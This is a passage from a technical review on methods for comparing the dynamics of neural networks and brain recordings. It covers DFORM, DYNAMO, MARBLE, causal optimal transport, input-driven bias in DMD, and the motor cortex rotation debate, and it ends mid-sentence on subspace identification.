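Fixed points are only a handful of states, and a search for them may miss some in a large network. In *DFORM*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing two systems' vector fields across the whole state space by learning the map $\varphi$ between the systems. They developed the idea at length in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025).

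Let the systems be $\dot x = f(x)$ and $\dot y = g(y)$. If $\varphi$ carries the state $x$ to $\varphi(x)$, its Jacobian $J_\varphi(x)$ carries the arrow $f(x)$ to $J_\varphi(x) f(x)$. The systems are *smoothly orbitally equivalent* if some smooth invertible $\varphi$, with a smooth inverse, satisfies

$$J_\varphi(x)\, f(x) = c(x)\, g(\varphi(x)), \qquad c(x) > 0.$$

The mapped vector must point in the same direction as the vector at the point it is mapped to, but their lengths may differ. The systems $\dot x = -x$ and $\dot x = -2x$ are therefore equivalent, although their eigenvalues differ. The method also has an optional mode that requires speeds to match by setting the ratio of the lengths, $c$, to 1 everywhere.

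Training minimizes the average of $1 - \cos\angle$ between carried and target arrows, once in each direction, over states drawn from a distribution the user chooses. The final score, the *orbital similarity*, is the smaller of the two average cosines. Chen and colleagues build $\varphi$ from an invertible linear map and a shift, followed by the flow of a learned vector field for a fixed time. Running that flow backward undoes it, so $\varphi$ always has an inverse. Their largest experiment, on a pair of 100-variable systems, took about 20 minutes on a GPU.

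Chen and colleagues first tested pairs of linear systems related by a known linear map, and alignment stayed above 0.95 even with 128 variables. When only a nonlinear map could relate the systems, a linear $\varphi$ still mostly scored above 0.8. The nonlinear part helped align two Van der Pol oscillators, which are two-variable systems that settle into a loop. Their loops had different shapes, and alignment rose from 0.904 with a linear map to 0.971 with a nonlinear one.

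Another test paired random recurrent networks with linearly transformed copies of themselves. Some training runs matched the Jacobians at the origin almost perfectly but misplaced the other fixed points. The best of five runs usually got both right. Many linear maps align the same two matrices, so a good match between linearizations doesn't establish that the nonlinear systems match. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of DSA, which doesn't provide a map between the original states that could be used to check the fixed points.

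Even a perfect $\varphi$ isn't unique. Moving every state along its trajectory for the same length of time leaves the vector field unchanged, so doing this before applying $\varphi$ gives another map that fits equally well. The learned map can therefore show that two flows match without determining which state of one network corresponds to which state of the other.

The score can also be high for systems that are not topologically equivalent. Let $f(x) = -x$ in 100 dimensions, and let $g$ be the same except that the sign is reversed in one coordinate. The origin is an attractor of the first system and a saddle of the second, so the two are not equivalent. Yet if $\varphi$ is the identity map, the average cosine over normally distributed states is $1 - 2/100 = 0.98$. One unstable direction in a hundred barely affects the average, although the flip-flop networks switch between states through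 saddles with a single unstable direction.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. Chen and colleagues compared five two-variable systems around a *bifurcation*, a parameter value at which the number or type of fixed points changes. The system at the bifurcation, which has a line of fixed points, scored as fairly similar to the systems on both sides. They consider this desirable because such systems behave alike over short times. The 2024 version likewise concludes, from networks trained on a standard neuroscience task, that dynamics can be functionally similar even when their attractors obviously differ. A high average cosine is better evidence of functional similarity than of equivalence.

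Full alignment requires both systems to have the same number of variables. When the numbers differ, Chen and colleagues match part of the larger system to a small template, such as a two-variable system with a circular loop. In an 18-variable system with no attractors, this located a saddle-type loop that simulation would have missed. They then tried the same template on 30 models with 100 units each, fitted to brain scans of people at rest. Models with a stable loop scored above roughly 0.8, as did a minority of the models without one.

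### One emulator for many networks

Aligning networks in pairs becomes expensive for large collections, since 100 networks make 4,950 pairs. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, instead train a single recurrent network to imitate all of them. Their method, DYNAMO, gives each network $n$ a short vector $\theta_n$, and the emulator follows

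$$\tilde x(t+1) = \tilde F(\theta_n, \tilde x(t), u(t)).$$

Feeding in a different $\theta$ makes the emulator imitate a different network. Training adjusts the emulator, the vectors and a map $V_n$ for each network to minimize

$$\frac1T \sum_t \| V_n(\tilde x(t)) - x_n(t) \|^2 + \lambda \, \frac1T \sum_t d\big(\tilde G(\tilde x(t)), G_n(x_n(t))\big),$$

averaged over input sequences and networks. The first term compares states and the second compares outputs, which $\tilde G$ and $G_n$ read from the states. Networks with similar dynamics should end up with similar vectors.

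The main tests used networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The vectors for these networks formed separate groups according to architecture and amount of training data. In a mixed collection, they were also separate from the vectors for networks trained to sort news stories by topic. Between two and six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation among the vectors. Intermediate values of $\theta$ also gave working networks. By adjusting $\theta$ on a few extra labelled examples, Cotler and colleagues reached 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 80.3 percent for the best network in the collection. These results show that the vectors contain some information about what the networks do.

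It is less clear how well the distance between two vectors measures a difference in dynamics. The objective has no term that pulls similar networks together or pushes different ones apart. The maps $V_n$ also need not be invertible, which makes the condition weaker than conjugacy. In principle, a large emulator could run two different dynamics side by side under the same $\theta$, with $V_1$ and $V_2$ each selecting the right one. The output term limits this, because all networks with the same kind of output share one $\tilde G$. Cotler and colleagues also tested image-recognition networks, treating successive layers as time steps. When they set $\lambda = 0$, these networks were no longer separated by amount of training data. The clusters of recurrent networks remained but changed shape.

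Cotler and colleagues also looked for fixed points of the emulator at several values of $\theta$. Networks that classify reviews store their running estimate along a line attractor, a row of nearly fixed points. These lines were short and fat for networks trained on half the data, tall and thin for those trained on all of it, and very similar within each group. Cotler and colleagues suggest that the networks within a group may be conjugate to one another, but call this speculative.

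### Local patterns of flow

The methods so far need a network that the researcher can run at will. For recordings, Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, introduced MARBLE, whose journal version appeared in *Nature Methods* as *MARBLE* (2025). The user supplies firing rates and labels that say which trials belong to the same experimental condition. The calculation then goes as follows:

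1. Attach to each recorded state an arrow for its direction of change, and link the state to its nearest neighbours.
2. Take the arrows within a few links of each state as its *local flow field*.
3. Train a neural network to compress every local flow field into a short vector, on the principle that adjacent states usually have similar surroundings.
4. Treat each condition or system as the cloud of its vectors, and compute the optimal transport distance between clouds.

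A comparison between separate networks has to ignore rotations of the local flow, so it loses some information. In a toy example with uniform and rotating flows, the rotation-invariant version captured only expansion and contraction and lost the direction of the uniform flows. A cloud also doesn't represent how its patches fit together, so two flows made of the same patches in the same proportions would be at distance zero even if the patches were arranged differently.

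Gosztolai and colleagues tested the distance on recurrent networks trained to report whether a stimulus appeared in both of two periods separated by a delay. Different random starts produced two solutions, and no continuous map could align their fixed points. They ran each network on 200 trials at each of several input strengths (*gains*). The distances separated the two solutions and placed the gains in order along a line. CCA separated the solutions but did not detect the effect of gain. Within one network, the distances split into two groups at the gain where accuracy fell from perfect to chance. Groups of trials from periods without a stimulus should all look alike, and the distances between them were close to zero.

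The tests on neural recordings mostly measured decoding. MARBLE's vectors predicted hand velocity from a macaque's premotor cortex better than two competing methods did, and they matched across rats after a linear alignment. Both results support the vectors as a description of neural activity. They are weaker evidence that MARBLE correctly measures the distance between two animals' dynamics, since nobody knows the true difference.

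### Noisy trajectories

Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, use a linear model to show why the fluctuations between repeated trials reveal dynamics that averages hide:

$$x(t) = A\,x(t-1) + b(t) + \Sigma\, w(t),$$

where $b(t)$ is an input that repeats on every trial and $w(t)$ is fresh random noise. The average trajectory follows $m(t) = A\,m(t-1) + b(t)$, so a suitable input can give two systems the same average whatever their $A$. The covariance at each moment follows

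$$P(t) = A\,P(t-1)A^\top + \Sigma\Sigma^\top.$$

The input has dropped out, but a difference in noise can still hide a difference in $A$.

Two units can have different dynamics but the same mean and variance. For example, one unit might keep 0.9 of its activity at each time step, with an input of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.19, while another keeps 0.5, with an input of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.75. Both settle to a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and no measure that treats each time step separately can distinguish them. The covariance between successive time steps can, because it is 0.9 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second.

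Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore collect the covariances between all pairs of moments in one large matrix $C$ and factor it as $C = LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above the diagonal. This $L$ turns a sequence of independent noise into a trajectory in which activity at each moment depends only on noise up to that moment. The covariance part of their *causal optimal transport* distance is

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_T} \| L_x - L_y\, \mathrm{diag}(R_1,\dots,R_T) \|_F.$$

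Each orthogonal matrix $R_t$ may mix the noise within one moment but not between moments. The same rotation or reflection aligns the neurons of the two populations at all times. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 sets the balance between averages ($\alpha = 0$) and covariances ($\alpha = 2$).

The ban on mixing across time matters when trajectories look alike but become predictable at different moments. Suppose that one neuron takes a tiny random step of size $\varepsilon$ and then amplifies it to size $\sigma$, while another stays silent and then jumps by a random amount of size $\sigma$. The ordinary optimal transport distance between them is $\varepsilon$, which vanishes as the first step shrinks. The causal distance stays large, because only the first neuron's early activity reveals where it will end. (The definition gives $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$, while the paper prints $\sqrt{\sigma^2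 + \varepsilon^2}$. The conclusion is the same.)

In their main test, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues made the problem of the three decision circuits harder by tuning the noise as well as the inputs, so that three systems with different attractors had the same averages and covariances at every time point. Causal optimal transport distinguished the systems. DSA also distinguished them when its delays and rank were well chosen, but it could fail with other settings.

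They also compared two image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, on ten prompts. Causal optimal transport grouped the trajectories by prompt, but DSA did not. A simpler distance that ignores correlations across time also grouped them by prompt, so causal optimal transport succeeded because it includes the noise, not because it accounts for those correlations.

The method uses only means and covariances, so it can miss differences between systems whose fluctuations are not Gaussian. It also needs many trials, because the covariance matrix for 100 neurons at 100 time points has about 50 million distinct entries. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues reduced the image generators' 16,384 dimensions to 10 before applying the method.

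### Whether inputs enter

Huang and colleagues object that DSA leaves out inputs, but this objection does not apply in the same form to every alternative. DYNAMO's equation includes an input $u(t)$ that may vary freely over time. However, all the networks must receive inputs in the same format, and $\theta$ summarizes a network's intrinsic dynamics and its response to input together.

Fixed-point graphs and DFORM can include constant inputs, which become part of the equations. In the fixed-point study, the researchers kept the constant signals for frequency and context and set the pulses and noisy streams to zero. DFORM can also handle inputs that stay constant for a period and then switch, but Chen and colleagues leave continuously varying inputs to future work.

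MARBLE accounts for inputs only through the trial labels. Gosztolai and colleagues assume that all trials with the same label share the same input, which may vary over time, and the method never uses the input's value. As a result, in their gain experiment, the distances grew when the gain changed, even though each network's weights stayed fixed. The larger distances correctly reflect a change in the flow, but they would mislead someone testing whether two circuits have the same intrinsic dynamics.

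With $\alpha = 2$, an input that repeats exactly on every trial does not affect the causal optimal transport distance between linear systems, but an input that varies between trials counts as noise. A unit with no memory might copy an input that keeps 0.9 of its value from step to step. That unit's activity can have exactly the same covariances as the activity of the unit above, which keeps 0.9 of its own activity, even though the memory is entirely outside the copying unit.

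These methods therefore do not all leave out external input, but none of the five gives separate distances for intrinsic dynamics and the effect of inputs. The table compares them with DSA and the geometric measures.

| Method | Data or equations required | Differences it ignores | Cost | Noise | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, linear CKA | Matched responses | Rotation, reflection; for CKA also scale | Low | Usually averaged out | Matched by design, not modelled |
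| DSA | Trajectories | Rotation, reflection of fitted coordinates | 30 seconds to minutes per pair | Not compared | None |
| Fixed-point graphs | Equations; equal numbers of fixed points | Most bending and stretching | A search and many short runs per network | None | Constant only |
| DFORM | Equations; equal dimensions for full alignment | Smooth invertible maps; speed, by default | About 20 minutes per pair at 100 variables | None | Constant or piecewise constant |
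| DYNAMO | Runnable networks, states, outputs and inputs | Whatever the learned maps $V_n$ absorb | One long training run for the whole set | None | Explicit, may vary over time |
| MARBLE | Firing rates and condition labels | Rotation of local flow; arrangement of patches | One training run for all conditions | Optional smoothing | Through labels only |
| Causal optimal transport | Many repeated trials | Rotation, reflection | Very large covariance matrices | Compared directly | Not modelled; repeated inputs cancel in covariances of linear systems |

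## How external inputs distort a comparison

The linear fits behind DSA can also attribute an input's correlation over time to the network that receives it. We can calculate the size of this error for a network with one unit. Leaving out the input can make the same network look different under different inputs, or hide the differences between two networks.

### The bias in a fit that omits the input

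Let the unit follow

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t),$$

with $x$ and $u$ both measured from their averages. A researcher who has recorded only $x$ regresses each value on the one before. The slope is

$$\hat a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x(t+1),\,x(t))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = a + b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

Statisticians call the last term omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the input has no effect ($b = 0$) or if the present state and the present input are uncorrelated.

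One might expect them to be uncorrelated, since $u(t)$ affects only the next state. But $x(t)$ is built up from earlier inputs, and most inputs resemble their own recent past. Suppose the input keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value at each step (its autocorrelation) and adds a fresh random amount $e$:

$$u(t) = \rho\,u(t-1) + e(t).$$

Multiplying the rules for $x(t+1)$ and $u(t+1)$ and averaging gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x,u) = a\rho\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,u) + b\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Solving this, and squaring the rule for $x$ to get its variance, we have

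$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,u) = \frac{b\rho}{1-a\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{b^2(1+a\rho)}{(1-a\rho)(1-a^2)}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The strength of the input cancels, and the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac{a+\rho}{1+a\rho}.$$

(It cancels because nothing else moves this unit. Independent noise inside the network would dilute the bias.)

| True $a$ | Input autocorrelation $\rho$ | Estimate from one past value | Eigenvalues from two past values |
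|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.966 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.9 and 0.9 |

White noise, which has no autocorrelation, does not distort the estimate. With the smoother input, the unit's activity appears to take about 20 steps to halve, when it actually takes one. For one-unit networks, the DSA distance is the difference between the two estimates, so DSA would give a distance of 0.466 between this network driven by white noise and the same network driven by the smoother input. It would also give a distance of 0 between the networks with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$ when their inputs are those in the middle rows.

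An external input can distort the comparison even when it is the same for both networks. With $\rho = 0.9$ in both cases, the estimates are 0.966 and 0.994, so they differ by only about 0.03 when the true difference is 0.4. A shared input with strong autocorrelation therefore tends to make networks look alike.

In less extreme cases, a comparison can still detect some of the differences in intrinsic dynamics. Huang and colleagues simulated random networks that received separate samples of the same kind of smoothed noise. DSA did not account for the noise but still partly grouped the networks by their intrinsic dynamics, with a silhouette score of 0.6 in an example run (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none).

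### Why more activity data cannot settle it

Delay embedding looks like a way out, because it recovers information that a single measurement lacks. Here it recovers too much. Since $b\,u(t) = x(t+1) - a\,x(t)$, we can eliminate the input from its own rule:

$$x(t+1) = (a+\rho)\,x(t) - a\rho\,x(t-1) + b\,e(t).$$

For $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, regression on two past values gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.45 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

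whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.9. Both numbers are right, but one belongs to the network and the other to its input, and the matrix doesn't tell us which. Takens's theorem concerns autonomous systems. When an input has dynamics of its own, the delayed values reconstruct the network and the source of the input together.

Exchanging $a$ and $\rho$ leaves the equation unchanged. If $b$ and the random amounts $e$ are also the same, the two systems produce statistically identical recordings. Longer recordings, more delays and nonlinear methods therefore cannot distinguish the systems using the activity alone.

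A third system also fits the recording: an undriven network of two units,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & b \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

with noise in the second unit and an electrode only in the first. What was an input is now an unrecorded neuron. The division into intrinsic dynamics and input depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the system, and only information from outside the recorded activity can say what crosses it. That information may be a measurement of $u$, or an experiment that changes $u$ and observes what happens.

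### The general form, and feedback

Networks with many units and inputs have the same bias in matrix form. With $Z$ and $Z'$ as in DMD, let the columns of $U$ hold the inputs. DMD with control (DMDc) regresses $Z'$ on $Z$ and $U$ together. What it leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with $Z$, so multiplying the fitted equation by the pseudo-inverse $Z^{+}$ gives

$$A_{\mathrm{DMD}} = A_{\mathrm{DMDc}} + B_{\mathrm{DMDc}}\,U Z^{+}.$$

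This equation is a rearrangement of a longer one that Huang and colleagues derive in an appendix. The matrix $UZ^{+}$ is the best linear prediction of the present input from the present state, so DMD attributes to the network any part of the input that the state predicts. The equation is exact for any recording in which the states vary in every direction, but it only relates two estimates and doesn't guarantee that the DMDc estimate is correct.

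The bias can also make DMD find recurrent dynamics in a network that has none. For example, suppose two units have no recurrent dynamics ($A = 0$) and copy their input ($B = I$), and the body returns their activity to them as input, rotated by a quarter turn. The activity then cycles through the four corners of the square exactly as it does in the quarter-turn network, and DMD returns the quarter-turn matrix. Cutting the feedback would end the rotation at the next step.

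Recording the input doesn't help when the input is a linear function of the state. The state then determines the input exactly, so infinitely many pairs of $A$ and $B$ fit the data equally well. Huang and colleagues list this among the cases where separating the dynamics from the input can be intractable.

### Task inputs and measured similarity

In a short conference abstract, *Heterogeneous Effect of Input and Task-optimization on the Dynamics of RNNs*, Fakharian, Ghalambor and colleagues (2025) asked whether DSA distances between trained networks reflect the training or the inputs. They trained plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, each from five random starts, on four cognitive tasks. In one task, the network had to give or withhold a response. In another, it had to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. All four tasks had the same phases (fixation, stimulus, delay and decision), so the researchers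 could apply DSA to each phase separately.

They compared trained networks with untrained networks that received the same task inputs. They also compared the same trained networks running on either the task inputs or random noise. In each case they placed the networks on a two-dimensional map of DSA distances and measured how well logistic regression could separate the groups. The separation varied a good deal with the architecture and the pair of tasks. When they mapped all these results together, the networks appeared to be organized mainly by the structure of their input, and less by training.

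The abstract's text gives no separation accuracies, and five networks per architecture and task is a small sample. The choice of noise is also a problem, because the noise was independent from step to step, whereas a stimulus or cue that lasts for a whole phase is strongly autocorrelated. This resembles the contrast between the top two rows of the table, where DSA would measure a difference even though the network's rule is the same. The result is good evidence that inputs can dominate DSA distances, but it doesn't show whether they also dominate the networks' intrinsic dynamics, because the fit never isolated those dynamics.

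### Rotations in motor cortex

The same ambiguity is central to a dispute about motor cortex, the region most directly involved in voluntary movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, prepared during a delay, and reached when a cue appeared. Each of the nine data sets included between 27 and 108 types of reach.

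Churchland and colleagues averaged the activity over trials for each type of reach, reduced it to six dimensions, and fitted

$$\dot x = M_{\mathrm{skew}}\,x, \qquad M_{\mathrm{skew}} = -M_{\mathrm{skew}}^{\top}.$$

A matrix of this kind can only rotate the state. The method, jPCA, then finds the plane with the strongest rotation. During the 200 milliseconds after activity left its preparatory state, the trajectories in this plane rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The plane accounted for 28 percent of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70 percent.

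A method that can fit only rotations might find them in any data, so it needs controls. An unconstrained matrix fitted the neural data only slightly better than one restricted to rotations. Neither simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity nor recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed consistent rotation. Fast and slow reaches also produced rotations of similar speed, which is hard to explain if the activity only represents the movement but is expected if a circuit with a fixed frequency generates the activity.

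These controls are strong evidence that the rotations are in the data, but much weaker evidence of where the rotations come from. Churchland and colleagues included an external input in their general model, $\dot r = f(r) + u$, but the jPCA fit has no $u$, so any input that can be predicted from the state becomes part of the fitted matrix. They wrote that the circuit responsible might be local or might include loops through the spinal cord and subcortical structures. They excluded only feedback from the moving limb during roughly the first 150 milliseconds, because the hand had not yet moved.

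Many researchers nevertheless took the rotations as a sign that motor cortex runs almost by itself once a movement begins. *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* (2024) explains the reasoning. If a nearly autonomous system describes the activity well, inputs have a clear role during preparation, when they bring the cortex to the right starting state, but no obvious one afterwards.

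Researchers at Janelia tested this directly in mice by using light to disturb the thalamus while the animals reached and grasped. Disturbing it at the start of a trial prevented the movement, and disturbing it at any later stage stopped the hand from progressing to its target. When the researchers instead forced the cortex into an abnormal state and then released it, it sometimes produced the normal reaching pattern immediately, without first returning to the usual starting state. This is hard to explain if the starting state determines everything that follows.

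Silencing the thalamus shows that the cortex needs its input, but this could be true even if the cortex generated the pattern itself and needed only steady background input. Two other results make that explanation less likely. Stimulating the thalamic fibres in cortex at different frequencies disrupted the movement to different degrees. In simultaneous recordings, thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex both helped to predict how cortical activity would change next, as expected if the cortex has its own dynamics but is also driven by input. The Janelia researchers concluded that the pattern generator for reaching and grasping is spread over several interacting brain regions.

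Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained recurrent networks to control a model arm using sensory feedback from it. The networks' activity rotated both with and without recurrent connections, as in a realistic version of the two copying units above. In monkeys holding a posture against sudden loads, the team found rotations in motor cortex and in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. Sani and Shanechi (2021), in their commentary *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, accepted that the motor cortex pattern may rely on signals from the moving limb.

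A network can also produce the rotations without any feedback. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* (2022) points out that an earlier model reproduced them without sensory input from the body. Either recurrence alone or feedback alone can produce rotations, so observing them is not evidence for one over the other.

Limb feedback could explain the rotations in the posture task without explaining how they begin in a prepared reach. In the posture task, a load displaces the limb first, so feedback is available from the start of the response. In the reaches that Churchland and colleagues analysed, most of the 200-millisecond window came before the hand moved. This timing argument doesn't apply to input from the thalamus or other parts of the cortex, which can arrive before any movement.

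### Replies and later work

Some critics questioned the significance of the rotations themselves. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019), a critical re-examination of the reaching study, notes that the fitted matrix has imaginary eigenvalues, so the model describes rotation by construction. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) reports strong rotations in a trained network during a delay and describes them as a by-product of neurons becoming active in sequence. For example, if one neuron peaks shortly before another, plotting their activities against each other gives a loop. The sequence could come from recurrent connections or from a series of inputs, so this objection weakens the case for autonomous dynamics but doesn't show that inputs produce the rotations.

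Researchers have since applied jPCA beyond the arm area of motor cortex. A survey in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) lists auditory, prefrontal and primary visual cortex among the regions, and watching cyclic visual stimuli among the tasks. With a cyclic stimulus, the rhythm may well come from the stimulus itself. The title of *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) suggests that results from one movement may not carry over to another. The monkeys in the original study only reached, whereas the mice at Janelia also had to grasp, which may explain some of the disagreement.

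More recent studies include measured inputs in the model or test where an autonomous model fails. *BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) fitted nonlinear models to motor cortex activity from a monkey making a series of reaches. Models that included the sensory stimuli fitted and forecast the activity and behaviour better than models without them. This result doesn't determine how much of the rotation during a single reach is intrinsic.

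*Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* describes two people who moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface by imagining movements. Autonomous models failed to account for the neural trajectories of sustained movements in both participants, although the two used different imagery strategies. This failure is more informative than a good fit would have been. As the one-unit example shows, an autonomous model can fit a driven system well by absorbing its input, so a good fit is weak evidence of autonomy. It is harder to explain why a sufficiently flexible autonomous model would fail on a system with no input. However, the study had only two participants, and the models may have failed only because they were too simple.

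The source of the input also remains uncertain. In *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei (2025) recorded from motor cortex while mice stepped over obstacles. The activity contained a preparatory signal that depended on the animal's proximity to the obstacle and persisted when either touch or vision was removed, so neither sense alone can be driving it. But cortical activity also tracked the state of the spinal circuit that produces the walking rhythm, which requires a signal from outside the cortex.

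Together, the experiments that manipulate inputs make it unlikely that motor cortex is autonomous during skilled reaching and grasping. How much the local circuit contributes to the rotation is still unknown, and recording more rotating activity would not answer that question.

### When an autonomous treatment is defensible

External inputs are least likely to distort a comparison when researchers have physically cut the circuit off from them. One example is the isolated leech nervous system that Churchland and colleagues used for comparison, in which 164 recorded neurons kept up the swimming rhythm. Spinal pattern generators come close, because they keep up their rhythm without signals from the brain, though they remain sensitive to those signals when present, according to the review *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025). An autonomous fit, which assumes no external inputs, therefore suits the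 isolated spinal cord better than the same circuit in an animal that is choosing its steps. Rhythm alone doesn't justify such a fit, since Churchland and colleagues also found rotations in the cortex of a walking monkey, where the rhythm could have reached the cortex from the spinal cord or the moving arm.

Delay periods are another reasonable candidate, because the stimulus has gone and the circuit has to hold the memory by itself. But a constant signal often remains, such as a cue to keep still or an instruction about which rule to follow. In a linear system, this signal does not distort the comparison if the researcher subtracts the average activity separately for each value of the signal. If the researcher instead subtracts one average across all trials, the signal acts as an input with $\rho = 1$, and the formula gives $\hat a = 1$ whatever the true $a$. A unit whose activity decays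 quickly then appears to have perfect memory, which is what experimenters hope to find in a delay period. In a nonlinear network, a constant signal can also change the intrinsic dynamics, so a fair comparison requires holding it fixed.

Inputs that fluctuate much faster than the network's own activity barely distort the comparison, because they behave like the white noise in the table. They can even improve the comparison by pushing the network's state in directions it would not otherwise move.

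An autonomous fit can also be the right description of a larger system. If the question is how cortex, spinal cord and limb behave together, their interactions are part of the intrinsic dynamics, and the fitted matrix should include them. Researchers can then fairly compare the animal's whole loop with that of a network controlling a model arm. If they instead compared it with the recurrent weights of a network without an arm, they would mistake the body's contribution for a difference between the circuits.

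## Estimating intrinsic and input-driven parts from recorded inputs

If researchers have recorded the input, they can remove the bias by including the input in the regression alongside the activity. But this requires recording the whole state too, which neuroscientists almost never do, and the unrecorded neurons distort the estimate of the input operator. Control engineers solved a version of this problem decades ago, and Huang and colleagues adapted their solution to compare neural systems.

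### Regressing on states and inputs together

Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, developed DMDc partly with epidemics in mind, where case counts follow the disease's own dynamics but also respond to vaccination. DMDc stacks the present states $Z$ on top of the present inputs $U$ and regresses the next states $Z'$ on both:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B \end{pmatrix} = Z' \begin{pmatrix} Z \\ U \end{pmatrix}^{+}.$$

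With $n$ state variables, the first $n$ columns of the fitted matrix are $A$ and the rest are $B$.

For the one-unit network with $a = 0.5$ and an input autocorrelation of $\rho = 0.9$, DMD estimated $a$ as 0.966, while DMDc recovers the correct values of both $a$ and $b$. Noise inside the network does not bias the DMDc estimates as long as it is unrelated to the present state and input. The estimates are less precise than they would be with a white-noise input, because a smooth input is correlated with the activity it drives. Here the two share 76 percent of their variance (if the unit has little noise), so estimating $a$ to a given precision takes about four times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated.

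Large recordings need to be reduced to fewer dimensions. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the stacked matrix finds the directions in which the data vary most, and DMDc keeps the strongest $p$ of them. These directions mix states with inputs, so they can't serve as coordinates for the state. Proctor and colleagues therefore apply a second SVD to the next states alone, keep $r < p$ directions, and express $A$ and $B$ in terms of these $r$ directions.

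For a simulated system with five state variables, two random inputs and 100 measurements, DMDc fitted a model that responded to inputs of every frequency just as the true system did. DMDc also recovered the eigenvalues more accurately than DMD on a 128 × 128 grid with five active spatial patterns. In both tests the measurements determined the full state.

If only the neural activity is delay-embedded, the SVD may discard the input. Suppose a researcher records two neurons and one input, and embeds only the neurons, with 150 delays. The stacked matrix then has 300 rows of activity and one row of input. If all rows have equal variance, the input makes up about 0.3 percent of the total. Huang and colleagues therefore embed inputs whenever they embed states.

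The joint SVD also depends on the units of measurement. Recording the input in millivolts instead of volts multiplies $U$ by 1,000 and changes which joint directions have the largest singular values. Separate SVDs for the states and the inputs, each with its own rank, avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues recommend them on the assumption that states and inputs are only weakly correlated. The regression must still use both sets of reduced coordinates at once, because inverting each block separately would give the plain DMD estimate of $A$, with the same bias.

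### How unrecorded neurons distort the input operator

Suppose an input reaches only a hidden unit $h$, which keeps 0.8 of its activity at each step and feeds a recorded unit $x$:

$$h(t+1) = 0.8\,h(t) + u(t), \qquad x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + h(t).$$

The true input operator is simple: a weight of 1 on the hidden unit and 0 on the recorded one. But the researcher has no $h$ to put into the regression. Replacing it with the inputs that produced it gives

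$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + u(t-1) + 0.8\,u(t-2) + 0.64\,u(t-3) + \dots$$

A regression on the present $x$ and many past inputs gives exactly these weights, with 0 for the present input and 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on for successively earlier inputs. The fitted $B$ therefore includes the hidden unit's decay, which is part of the intrinsic dynamics.

This can make identical input operators look different. If a second network differs only in that its hidden unit keeps 0.3 of its activity, its weights are 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on. The two networks' lists of weights are then about 1.12 apart in Euclidean distance.

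Adding delayed activity to the regression doesn't settle the matter. With two past values of $x$, another equation fits just as well:

$$x(t+1) = 1.3\,x(t) - 0.4\,x(t-1) + u(t-1).$$

Here the input has one weight, and the matrix of the delayed activities has the correct eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.8. But in a regression with many delays of both $x$ and $u$, both equations are exact solutions, and so is every weighted average of them. Without noise, the data give no reason to prefer the equation that puts the 0.8 in $A$, and the pseudo-inverse returns the solution with the smallest weights.

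Huang and colleagues derive the same bias for any linear network. With subscripts $o$ for observed and $h$ for hidden neurons, the weights on the present and past inputs are

$$B_o, \quad A_{oh}B_h, \quad A_{oh}A_{hh}B_h, \quad A_{oh}A_{hh}^2B_h, \quad \dots$$

Only $B_o$ is free of intrinsic dynamics. Accordingly, in simulations of partly observed networks, DMDc compared input operators much less reliably than it compared intrinsic dynamics.

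### Recovering the hidden state

*Subspace identification* estimates the hidden state first and fits $A$ and $B$ afterwards. It assumes the model

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t),$$

where $x$ is now the full state, hidden units included, and the researcher records only $y$ and $u$. The method relies on the fact that the past can affect the future only through the present state. In the example, with $x_1$ for the recorded unit, three successive outputs are

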